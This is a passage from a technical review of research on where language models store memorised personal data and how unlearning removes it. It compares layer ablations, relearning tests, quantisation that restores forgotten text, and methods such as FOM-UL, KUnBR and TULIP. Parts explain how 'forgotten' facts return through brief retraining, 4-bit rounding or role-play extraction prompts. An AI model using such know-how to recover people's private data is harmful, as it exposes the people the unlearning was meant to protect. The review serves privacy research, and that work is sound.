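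In *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (2022), Diera, Lell and colleagues trained BERT to sort Enron emails into seven categories and blog posts into 39 topics, tasks for which memorising names is of little use. They compared full fine-tuning with partial fine-tuning, which trained only the last of BERT's 12 layers and a new classifier. They also tried partial fine-tuning with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to the updates.

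After training, they replaced the classifier with BERT's pre-trained word-prediction layer and generated 20,000 texts from each model. They searched these for names and other entities that appeared in the fine-tuning data but not in BERT's pre-training data. These are the percentages of people's names they found using prompts taken from unrelated web pages:

| Model | Enron emails | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|
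| No fine-tuning | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Partial, with differential privacy | 0.8 | under 0.1 |

The model that was not trained on the emails produced almost as many of the names as the partially fine-tuned one, and more than the fully fine-tuned one. Diera and colleagues suggest that many of the names are simple enough for BERT to assemble by chance from common word fragments. The differences between full and partial fine-tuning are therefore poor evidence about where BERT stores names. Differential privacy sharply reduced the matches, but made the generated text much worse and lowered accuracy on the Enron task from 86 to 68 per cent.

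### Switching off attention in the highest layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off attention in one layer at a time without changing the weights. They made each token attend only to itself, because replacing the attention output with zeros tended to make the models produce gibberish. They tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on 15,000 memorised texts for each family.

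In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, switching off attention in many of the layers from 18 upwards greatly reduced recitation of memorised text but barely affected performance on general benchmarks. Switching it off in the lower layers also prevented recitation, but benchmark accuracy fell to chance. Switching it off in the first layer sometimes left benchmark scores high, but the model couldn't write coherent text. The pattern was similar in the other models, although the larger ones kept more of their memorised text.

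Menta and colleagues also derive a limit on how much switching off attention in one layer can change that layer's output at the last token. Leaving out an approximation error, it is

change ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − a)

where W is a linear approximation of the MLP, M is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's, and a is the share of attention that the last token normally gives to itself. If a is close to 1, switching off attention changes little. In the next layer, the limit on the change grows by a factor of (1 + ‖W‖)(1 + a), using that layer's values. With ‖W‖ = 1 and a = 0.5, this factor is 3. A change low in the model has more layers in which to grow, though an upper limit can't show that it actually will.

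The evidence suggests that reciting a text depends on the upper layers, but it gives less support to their stronger conclusion that attention in those layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. When they switched off attention in any quarter of the layers, exact recitation fell to nearly zero. The top quarter stood out only because losing its attention did the least damage to other abilities. Geva and colleagues' account of recall would predict much the same result, since attention in the upper layers extracts information that the model has often retrieved lower down.

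Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. The GPT-Neo test required 50 correct tokens in a row. If a change left each token with a 98 per cent chance of being right, the model would complete only about 36 per cent of the passages. Menta and colleagues also counted individual matching tokens, but they always chose the model's most likely token, so sampling or a more targeted attack might have recovered more. Because the weights never changed, switching attention back on would restore the original model.

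### How easily the knowledge returns

Experiments in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* show that a collapse in a model's output can be misleading. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of 100 requests, then briefly fine-tuned the model on all the forgotten texts. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. Drift measures how far the hidden states moved from their original positions, averaged over the layers.

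| Learning rate | Stage | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Drift on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | Unlearned | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.000003 | Retrained | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | Unlearned | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.000005 | Retrained | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | Unlearned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133.2 |
| 0.00003 | Retrained | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 |

At the two lower learning rates, the model seemed to have lost nearly all its ability, but brief retraining restored it. The retraining data didn't include the retained texts, so relearning the forget set can't easily explain the recovery on the retain set. At least some of the model's ability must have survived the collapse. At the highest rate, the hidden states moved much further and accuracy didn't recover on either set, so the damage was general and lasting.

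None of these runs trained only the upper layers, so the claim about small changes near the output depends on the mathematical argument. After a single unlearning request, the main directions of the hidden states changed very little at any depth, though slightly more in the lowest and final layers. The main texts were abstracts, code and mathematics, so the recovery of general accuracy on them doesn't prove that an individual phone number would return.

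The results also cast doubt on membership tests. At the highest learning rate, retraining raised the AUC of one attack from 0.261 to 0.745, although the model still got only 2.1 per cent of the forget set right. The attack relies on the probabilities of the least likely tokens, which can separate two sets of texts even when the model has lost most of its ability to predict either. This weakens the case for training layers 12–14 of OLMo-1B, because that case was based on a membership test.

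In the main experiments, retraining on as little as 10 per cent of the forget set restored performance. Combining gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the weights it identifies as influential, produced more lasting forgetting. In one run, forget accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 per cent. Retain accuracy fell from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent. This retraining test was much easier to pass than the one in the main experiments, because the retraining data contained none of the forgotten texts.

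## How the way a fact was learned changes where it is found

Agrawal and Huang removed details about invented people by training layers 0–5 of OLMo, while Menta and colleagues stopped models from reciting text by switching off attention in layers near the top. Some of this disagreement comes from the methods, but the models had also learned the material differently. They learned some of it in pretraining and some in fine-tuning, and the number of times they had seen it varied. The tests also differed, with some requiring an exact passage and others a link between a name and an attribute.

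| Study | Learned in | What the model had to produce | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichin and colleagues | Pretraining | Exact text | 0–3 of 16, for often-repeated text |
| Menta and colleagues | Pretraining | Exact text | 18–23 of 24 |
| Guo and colleagues | Pretraining | An athlete's sport | 2–7 of 28 |
| Nief and colleagues | Fine-tuning | An actor's co-star | The last quarter, for recall at the end of the prompt |
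| Agrawal and Huang | Fine-tuning | Details of invented people | 0–5 of 32 |

These studies used different models and methods, so comparing them can't show which difference in learning affects where a fact is found. Experiments that vary how the model learned, or that classify its memorised material by type, are more informative.

### Guessed text and recalled text

*Guess or Recall?* tested whether models recite all memorised text in the same way. The researchers used 64-token passages from the training data of three Pythia models, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. As in Eichin and colleagues' study, a passage counted as memorised if the model could complete its second half exactly. For each passage, they recorded how strongly each token attended to every earlier token. This gives a 64 × 64 grid for each layer, much like an image, so they trained small image classifiers to sort the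 grids by kind of memorisation. If two kinds rely on the same attention patterns, the classifiers should confuse them.

They compared 54 ways of dividing up the passages. An earlier scheme, with categories similar to the recited and recollected texts in Eichin and colleagues' study, did poorly. In its worst category, the classifiers had an F1 score of 64.7 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a category that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right.) The best scheme scored at least 89.0 in each of its three categories:

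- Non-memorised text.
- Guesses, which are memorised passages where the opening largely determines at least half of the continuation, for example through repetition.
- Recall, which covers all other memorised text.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, guesses stood out most in the sixth layer, where attention linked the continuation to similar text in the opening. Recall stood out in the last six layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. Non-memorised text stood out most in the middle layers.

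This could explain why Stoehr and colleagues found an important attention head near the bottom of GPT-Neo, while Menta and colleagues found that the top layers mattered. Code made up 54 per cent of Stoehr and colleagues' passages, and its strict syntax makes it easier to predict. Switching off attention in the upper layers would disrupt recall but do less damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

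A model can produce personal data by guessing or by recall. When Luo and colleagues' models completed a phone number after seeing a nearly identical fax number, they were probably guessing. A model would have to recall a number unrelated to anything in the prompt. A search that mixed the two cases could identify both early and late layers, even though the guessed numbers may not be stored anywhere.

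How often a text appeared in the training data mattered less than one might expect. The two best schemes did not use this count, and texts seen only a few times did not form a distinct category. Eichin and colleagues found that other training overwrites often-repeated texts in layers 0–3, but they measured how a model keeps or loses a text during training. Extra copies might stop a text from fading without changing how attention helps the model recite it.

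The classifiers used only attention as input, so they can't show what the MLPs contribute. They also show which layers can be used to recognise recall, but those may not be the layers needed for recall. Testing this would require switching off layers separately for guessed and recalled texts.

### Linking a fact to a name

A model can recite a biography and still fail to answer a question about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. They trained 12-layer models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, and then tested them with questions about the other half.

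With one biography per person, a model learned to predict the biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about the people. Accuracy was 41 per cent with five rewordings of each biography in a fixed sentence order, 70 per cent with five copies whose sentences were shuffled but not reworded, and 96.6 per cent with five versions that were both reworded and shuffled. Even a larger model that saw each single biography 1,350 times failed the questions.

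To find out why, they trained probes on the last hidden layer at several points in each biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2 per cent of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name. When it had seen five varied biographies per person, the probe was right almost every time, even before the text had given any of the six details. Apparently, the model trained on single biographies had learned to infer the employer from the birth date, university and other details together, while the one trained on varied biographies had tied the employer directly to the person's name.

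Allen-Zhu and Li probed only the last layer, so their results show where in the text a fact becomes readable, but not which layers hold it. The position still matters for studies of layers, because researchers using causal tracing often look for a fact at the last token of a person's name. If the model has tied Federica Azure's number to a whole paragraph, tracing a short question about her may find nothing at any layer. The model might also fail that question but still give her number after the right paragraph, so the question alone is a poor test of whether the number has been removed.

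A fact mentioned only once can still become easier to extract. When the training data included varied biographies of some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with only one biography. The many descriptions of celebrities in web data could likewise make facts about less famous people easier to extract.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning works better when the model has learned from paraphrased descriptions, and that it is difficult to remove just one fact from a longer passage the model has learned. Paraphrasing may help because varied descriptions tie each fact to the name, which gives unlearning a clearer target.

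Agrawal and Huang's results suggest that answering questions and reciting text may depend on different parts of a transformer block. After training the MLPs in layers 0–5 of OLMo-7B, the model could still answer about half as many forget-set questions as after training attention in those layers. Text overlap was only slightly lower with MLP training, though the answer and overlap scores aren't directly comparable.

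### Rare details and longer training

In *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers studied when fine-tuning makes a model memorise sensitive details. They split each dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each token:

advantage = log p(token | model trained on the record) − log p(token | model trained on the other half)

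If the model trained on Federica's record gives the next digits of her phone number a probability of 0.5 and the other model gives them 0.05, the advantage is log 10, or about 2.3. Anything both models learn, such as the usual format of a phone number, largely cancels out.

The data included student essays with real personal details, synthetic job applications, and clinical cases with invented patient codes. Most experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Memorisation kept rising well after the epoch at which the models performed best on new examples, and levelled off after about ten times as many epochs. It was also higher with smaller datasets and higher learning rates.

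Some of the synthetic applications contained a number that could be derived from other details using a hidden rule. When a model could learn the rule, it derived the number and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard, it memorised each applicant's number.

Stopping training at the usual point protected rare details least. In one test, 1 per cent of 2,000 examples were questions about an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly when they were mixed with ordinary examples than when it trained on them alone. The ordinary examples kept improving the overall result, so training continued and the model trained on the rare numbers more times. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then added a penalty for large advantages, which brought memorisation in this test close to the level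 of an untrained model with little loss of performance.

They didn't examine individual layers, so it is unknown whether longer training moves a detail to higher or lower layers. But two models described as fine-tuned on the same private records can differ greatly in how firmly they retain those records, so it is risky to compare their layers without checking for this difference.

### Pretrained knowledge and fine-tuned skills

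Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, used causal tracing to compare the 32-layer Llama2-7B with versions fine-tuned for mathematics, code and commonsense questions. They added noise to randomly chosen tokens, not just to a subject's name, and summed the recovered probability over every token of the correct answer. In the original model, the lower layers had the largest shares of the total effect, and fine-tuning shifted the effect towards higher layers. They conclude that pretrained world knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and that fine-tuning puts knowledge of a task in higher ones.

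They also trained only the bottom few or top few layers of the model on mathematics data. AddSub is a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and both columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| 0–1 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| 0–5 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| 30–31 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| 26–31 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training the top layers taught the model more arithmetic and barely damaged its general knowledge. This fits the sharp fall in OLMo-7B's MMLU accuracy in the official SHA256 run.

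The tracing gives weaker evidence about where fine-tuning stores personal facts. Solving an arithmetic problem is a skill, and the fine-tuned model may use its upper layers to work out the answer or format it. The comparison also used the same kinds of problem in both models, so it didn't contrast facts learned in pretraining with facts learned later.

The study also found that ordinary LoRA training made large changes to attention matrices in the lower layers, and that the size of the changes across layers hardly matched the tracing results. This complicates the conclusion, because fine-tuning can change the lower layers substantially even when tracing locates the fact in higher layers. Nief and colleagues' work on invented films, which found two routes to a fact, is closer to the case of personal data.

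### Adapters in attention and projection layers

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared different parts of the blocks instead of different depths. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B with LoRA adapters in the attention layers, in what they call the projection layers, or in both. They then measured how well a membership inference attack could recognise the training texts. These are the attack's AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

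| Where the adapters were | Wikipedia text | Sentences written from facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.552 | 0.727 |
| Projection | 0.579 | 0.778 |
| Both | 0.616 | 0.804 |

The second dataset, WebNLG, resembles the personal-data case more closely, because each example turns "subject, relation, object" facts into a sentence. The placements ranked in the same order under three other attacks on both datasets.

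Hou and colleagues see this as support for Meng and colleagues' evidence that MLPs store facts. However, "projection" could refer to matrices in either the MLP or attention, and Hou and colleagues don't specify which they trained. Using both placements also adds trainable weights, which could by itself increase memorisation. The order is more reliable than the scores, because attention adapters had an AUC of 0.787 on the Wikipedia text in the study's main experiment.

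The same experiment also trained only the output layer of Llama2-7B, which raised the AUC to 0.889. Llama2-7B has separate input and output matrices, so the input embedding can't explain this increase, although it could explain the result of Mireshghallah and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. Training the whole model raised the AUC to almost 1. Training the whole model also leaked more than training only the output layer in the smallest GPT-2, which is the opposite of what Mireshghallah and colleagues found. How much an output layer leaks seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

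### Forgetting invented authors and real celebrities

In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), Ma, Feng and colleagues tested whether unlearning works differently for people a model learned about in pretraining and people it learned about in fine-tuning. Entity-level unlearning aims to remove everything a model knows about a person, not just a list of facts. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on TOFU's invented authors and chose 20 of them to forget. They also chose 20 celebrities the model knew from pretraining, keeping only questions it already answered correctly. They applied five unlearning methods to one person at a time.

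When the unlearning target was a celebrity, performance on other celebrities and on general knowledge followed similar trends. When the target was an invented author, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than general knowledge. Ma and colleagues conclude that entities added by fine-tuning are more vulnerable to unlearning.

This is only indirect evidence that people learned through fine-tuning are easier to remove, because it measures damage to people the model was supposed to keep. The retain set may also have contributed, since it contained general-knowledge questions and so protected pretrained facts better than it protected the invented authors. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in a related experiment on the chat version of the model, gradient ascent also damaged the other invented authors most, and it uses no retain set.

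Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, using two models that answer questions about images. They compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with invented landmarks, after teaching the models the invented items by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, knowledge of the invented items fell sharply within the first epoch, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

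They also give a theoretical reason for the difference. A model fine-tuned on new facts can forget them without losing earlier knowledge by returning to its weights from before fine-tuning. A nearly harmless solution therefore exists, although an unlearning method won't necessarily find it. Pretrained facts have no such starting point, and under the proof's assumptions, a model that forgets them always loses some other knowledge.

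### Benchmarks that add personal facts by fine-tuning

TOFU and the SemEval competition both add their invented people by fine-tuning, so their scores may overstate how well the same methods would remove a phone number learned in pretraining. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, points out that fine-tuned models often lose earlier knowledge when they train on something new, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. To check this, researchers could train the same model on unrelated text for the same number of steps and measure how many forget-set answers it loses.

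Benchmarks also provide the exact questions from which the model learned its facts. A developer who receives a deletion request about a real person usually has no such list. Ma and colleagues simulated this by having the model generate its own questions and answers about each author. Using NPO and a retain loss, they got a forget quality of 0.525 with the original questions but only 0.088 with the generated ones.

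The layers that work best on a benchmark may not be the right ones for pretrained facts. Agrawal and Huang, Dosajh and Sanghi, and Ko and colleagues all tested their chosen layers on people whose details the models had learned through fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' work on athletes' sports is an exception.

A better test would add invented people during pretraining, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and vary the number of copies and the wording of each biography. Researchers could then compare layers at several depths, with the controls that Agrawal and Huang's experiment lacked, and check the results against a model that never saw the biographies.

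## Choosing which layers to fine-tune from the data

The layers that suit one set of facts may not suit another, so several methods use the forget and retain sets to choose the layers each time. Most of these methods use gradients, but TULIP uses hidden states and can pick a different layer for each token of an answer.

### Comparing the sizes of two gradients

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, present a method called FOM-UL. It looks for layers where training can affect the forget set a lot and the retain set only a little. For each layer l, they measure the length of the loss gradient on some forget examples and on some retain examples:

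score(l) = ‖∇_l L(F)‖ / (‖∇_l L(R)‖ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Both gradients cover the same weights, so the ratio largely removes the advantage that bigger layers have when researchers compare gradient sizes directly.

FOM-UL trains the layers whose score is above a threshold, up to a maximum number, and freezes the rest. Here is an invented example with three layers:

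| Layer | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 2, FOM-UL trains only layer 5, even though layer 24 has a forget gradient three times as large. Each step changes the weights of the chosen layer by

Δθ = a∇L(F) + b∇D − c∇L(R)

where a, b and c are step sizes. The first term raises the loss on the forget set and the last lowers it on the retain set. D is a mismatch loss, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on forget prompts have moved from the original ones, and training increases it. If one weight in layer 5 has gradients of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1 for the three losses, and every step size is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.011.

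After a round of training, the researchers test how much of the forget text the model still reproduces. If the overlap exceeds a limit (they suggest 0.05), they unfreeze the frozen layer with the highest score and train again. In the example, they would add layer 24 and then layer 18. They calculate the scores only once, on the original model, so the ranking doesn't reflect any changes during unlearning.

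### Comparing their directions

FOM-UL's score ignores the direction of the gradients. Suppose a layer has only two weights, with a forget gradient of (3, 4) and a retain gradient of (4, 3). Both have a length of 5, so the score is 1. The cosine between them is 0.96, so a step along the forget gradient also raises the retain loss. If the retain gradient were (4, −3), the score would still be 1, but the cosine would be 0, and a small step along the forget gradient would hardly affect the retain loss.

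Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *DUTir at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used this cosine to choose what they call control layers. They shuffled the answers in the competition data and calculated the gradients from these wrong answers without updating the model. They then excluded layers whose gradients were too large or too small, and layers where the forget and retain gradients pointed in similar directions. In the remaining layers, they applied gradient ascent to a random half of the forget set and ordinary training to 80 per cent of the retain set.

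Wang and colleagues' 7B entry came ninth, with a final score of 0.266. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.509 to 0.467, but its task aggregate was just 0.205. Agrawal and Huang reached a task aggregate of 0.964 by training layers 0–5, though their MMLU accuracy fell much more. Leaving out half of the forget set may explain much of the difference, because training a model to forget one person's random phone number doesn't help it forget another's. Wang and colleagues don't name the layers they chose or compare them with others, so the low score is weak evidence against using the cosine to choose layers.

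### FOM-UL's results

Ranjan and colleagues tested FOM-UL on factual questions from TOFU. These results are for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, on a scale they compress to 0–10. Residual text measures how much of the forget set the model still reproduces. Privacy distance compares a membership attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a model retrained without the forget set, so zero is ideal. SURE, a rival method, trains only the weights most relevant to the forget set. LUNAR steers one layer's MLP output towards what it produces when the model declines to answer.

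| Method | Residual text | Privacy distance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| SURE with gradient ascent | 2.08 | 4.24 | 1.98 |
| FOM-UL with gradient ascent | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 3.40 | 1.96 |
| FOM-UL with NPO | 1.58 | 2.66 | 2.34 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| FOM-UL with all three losses | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

With gradient ascent, SURE left less residual text, while FOM-UL had a better privacy distance and higher utility. With NPO, the two left about the same amount of residual text, and FOM-UL again had a better privacy distance and higher utility. The version with all three losses did best on every measure. When the researchers used role-play and similar tricks, they extracted forgotten answers from it in 11.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 16.5 per cent for SURE with NPO and 19.8 per cent for LUNAR.

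They also varied the layers while keeping the losses the same. Training four high-scoring layers in the middle and upper parts of the model left a residual text score of 1.42 and a utility of 2.91, while training four layers near the input left a residual score of 4.80 and a utility of 2.05. Agrawal and Huang's experiment lacked this equal-sized comparison, and the layers that did better here are higher than the ones their results favoured. Training more layers lowered the residual score by less and less, to 1.30 with eight layers and 1.28 with twelve, and utility fell to 2.80 with twelve.

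These numbers may be unreliable. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B has the same four scores on TOFU as on three other datasets, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. The researchers also report training 7 million weights in Llama-2-7B, but a single attention matrix in that model has about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096), so it is unclear which parts of the chosen layers they trained.

### How rounding can undo an update

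Developers often quantise a finished model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Ranjan and colleagues designed FOM-UL partly to withstand this, because rounding the weights can bring forgotten facts back. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, give the spacing between the permitted values as

s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

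where N is the number of bits. Each weight is replaced by the nearest multiple of s. If the largest weight is 0.64, s is 0.005 at 8 bits and 0.08 at 4 bits.

Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 0.100 to 0.110. If 8-bit quantisation rounds weights to multiples of 0.005, the two values stay distinct, but at 4 bits both round to 0.08. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantised model will behave much as the model did before unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, with unlearning methods that also protect utility, models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation.

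But small updates can survive if they are spread over many weights. Suppose thousands of weights each rise by 0.01 and start at random positions between multiples of 0.08. About one in eight will cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.08, so the average change is still 0.01. Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* and trace much of the recovery to rounding that happens earlier, during unlearning.

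Many unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which larger weights have wider spacing. Near 0.1, the spacing is about 0.0005, so adding 0.00001, a typical training step, doesn't change the weight. The program discards the remainder each time, so even thousands of such steps have no effect. At this step size, only weights within about 0.004 of zero can change. The 4-bit rounding in the example sets every weight between −0.04 and 0.04 to zero, which erases those changes.

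Yuan and Yuan tested this by making Llama-2-7B forget news articles. Training with a widely used program left 83 per cent of the weights unchanged. The model's score for reciting the articles was zero after unlearning but rose to 30.2 after one kind of 4-bit quantisation. The original model, quantised in the same way, scored 46.8. They then changed only the rounding during training, rounding up or down at random so that the result was right on average. With this change, 92 per cent of the weights changed, and the score after quantisation was 0.09.

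Both models had trained well past the point of forgetting. When training stopped earlier, quantisation raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with random rounding. Random rounding also produced larger updates, which probably explains part of the difference. The type of quantisation mattered too, as two common 4-bit methods that set the spacing between rounded values separately for every 128 weights brought back little text.

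Abitante and colleagues' experiments also show that quantisation doesn't always restore forgotten text. After they trained all of Llama-2-7B to forget news or books, 4-bit quantisation never raised recitation by more than 0.4 points out of 100. Some of those models had forgotten little, but three had stopped reciting the books entirely and still did not recite them after quantisation. One of the three, trained with plain gradient ascent, had also lost the knowledge it was meant to keep. To guard against recovery, they recommend LoRA adapters, which allow larger updates. Their search favoured adapters in all the linear matrices over adapters in only the MLPs or only attention.

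### FOM-UL after quantisation

FOM-UL makes larger changes in fewer layers, which is meant to keep rounding from erasing them. Ranjan and colleagues report that 5.6 per cent of its updated weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 2.8 per cent for SURE with NPO and 0.7 per cent for gradient difference on the whole model. But a weight can move half a step and still round to the same value. In the earlier example, a weight that rises from 0.07 to 0.11 still rounds to 0.08.

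The direct test was less favourable. These are the residual text scores for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Before quantisation | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| NPO on the whole model | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 |

At 4 bits, FOM-UL's score had nearly doubled and was no longer better than SURE's, although its utility was still higher (2.04 compared with 1.80). Ranjan and colleagues also claim a residual memorisation rate of 1.22 per cent at 4 bits, but that doesn't match their table, where 2.44 corresponds to 24.4 on a 100-point scale.

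Training only a few layers doesn't guarantee large updates either. Yuan and Yuan trained only layers 52–55 of Qwen3.8-27B, a 64-layer model, to forget some of the fictional authors in TOFU. With ordinary rounding, 90 per cent of the weights in those layers stayed the same, and the forget score fell from 59.9 to just 58.4. With random rounding, the forget score fell to 8.4 and was 9.0 after 4-bit quantisation, but the retain score dropped from 59.7 to 40.7. Rounding could also distort comparisons between layers. If a layer has larger weights, more of its updates may disappear, making it seem less useful for unlearning than it is.

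### Getting past layers that mask a fact

Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts can bring back the others. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2026), Guo, Wen and colleagues blame what they call cover layers. Unlearning changes these layers so that they block an answer that other layers still hold. Once the answer no longer reaches the output, further training has little effect on the layers that hold it. Their method, KUnBR, tries to get around this in four steps:

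1. Apply gradient difference to the whole model.
2. Estimate each layer's "knowledge density" by adding up the absolute values of its gradients on the forget set and dividing by the total for all layers. Then choose the groups of neighbouring layers with the highest density.
3. Copy one of these groups into the original model, in place of the same layers there. Freeze the rest and apply gradient difference to the copied group.
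4. Move the group back into the unlearned model, and repeat with the next group.

The original model has no cover layers, so if the copied group still helps to produce Federica Azure's number, the number can reach the output and training can change the weights responsible. But the frozen layers may also contain the number, so training could simply teach the copied group to mask it.

Density rises sharply in the last two layers, and the researchers exclude any group that contains them. They suspect that the rise comes from those layers' role in producing the output rather than from more knowledge being stored there. SANI, by contrast, resets half of the last layer.

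One of their tests used multiple-choice questions about people's randomly assigned birthdays. After unlearning, they retrained each model on some of the forgotten birthdays and tested it on the rest. Since the dates are random, learning one gives no clue to another. These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and scored 99.3 before unlearning:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
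|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 | 87.2 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 88.5 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 | 80.2 |
| NPO | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| KUnBR | 36.9 | 43.9 |

Before retraining, gradient ascent scored slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but retraining brought back most of the birthdays. Far fewer came back with KUnBR, though its score of 43.9 per cent was still well above chance. KUnBR without the copying step is just gradient difference, so comparing their rows suggests that copying accounts for most of the improvement. On Zephyr-7B, however, KUnBR had no such advantage on birthdays, scoring 47.1 per cent after retraining, compared with 46.5 for gradient difference.

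The choice of layers also mattered. Targeting groups of layers near the output hardly reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set, and targeting groups near the input reduced it only slightly. Targeting all groups equally reduced it a little more, and choosing groups by density reduced it most. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On another dataset, accuracy after retraining ranged from 15.2 to 50.0 per cent depending on the number of groups and the share selected, with no clear pattern.

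### Finding the layer where an answer is complete

*TULIP* tests how early the hidden states contain an answer. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on all of TOFU's invented authors, and another copy, the oracle, on all but 10 of them. For each token in an answer about those 10 authors, they ran the oracle on the question and the answer so far. After a given layer, they replaced the oracle's hidden state at the last position with the state from the copy fine-tuned on all the authors, then ran the oracle's remaining layers.

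On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, since many follow from grammar or the question. With the replaced state, it predicted 100% correctly. The oracle had never seen these authors, so the missing information must have come from the single vector it received. In causal tracing, by contrast, later layers may add facts that the model already knows.

Replacing the state after the last layer is almost certain to work, because only the output layer remains. How early the replacement starts to work is more informative. The researchers define a token's formation–readout boundary as the earliest layer where the replacement works and also works at every later layer. For example, if it works at layer 17, fails at 18 and works from 19 to 31, the boundary is 19. The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the oracle couldn't predict on its own.

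The boundary marks the layer where the answer is complete at the end of the prompt. The weights that store the answer may be in much earlier layers if attention copied it from the author's name.

A developer wouldn't have an oracle, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which the correct token stays top-ranked. If h is the normalised hidden state at that layer and w is the output matrix's row for the correct token, the losses are

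forget loss = average of cos²(h, w)

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set and all layers

total loss = λ × forget loss + retain loss

where λ sets the strength of forgetting. A cosine of 0.3 gives a forget loss of 0.09. Training pushes the cosine towards zero, where the lens gives the correct token a score of zero. A negative cosine also increases the loss, so training has no incentive to keep pushing the answer down, as it does in gradient ascent.

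### Where TULIP leads and where it doesn't

These are the average forget quality scores from three runs on TOFU, where higher is better:

| Model | Authors to forget | TULIP | LUNAR | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
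| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

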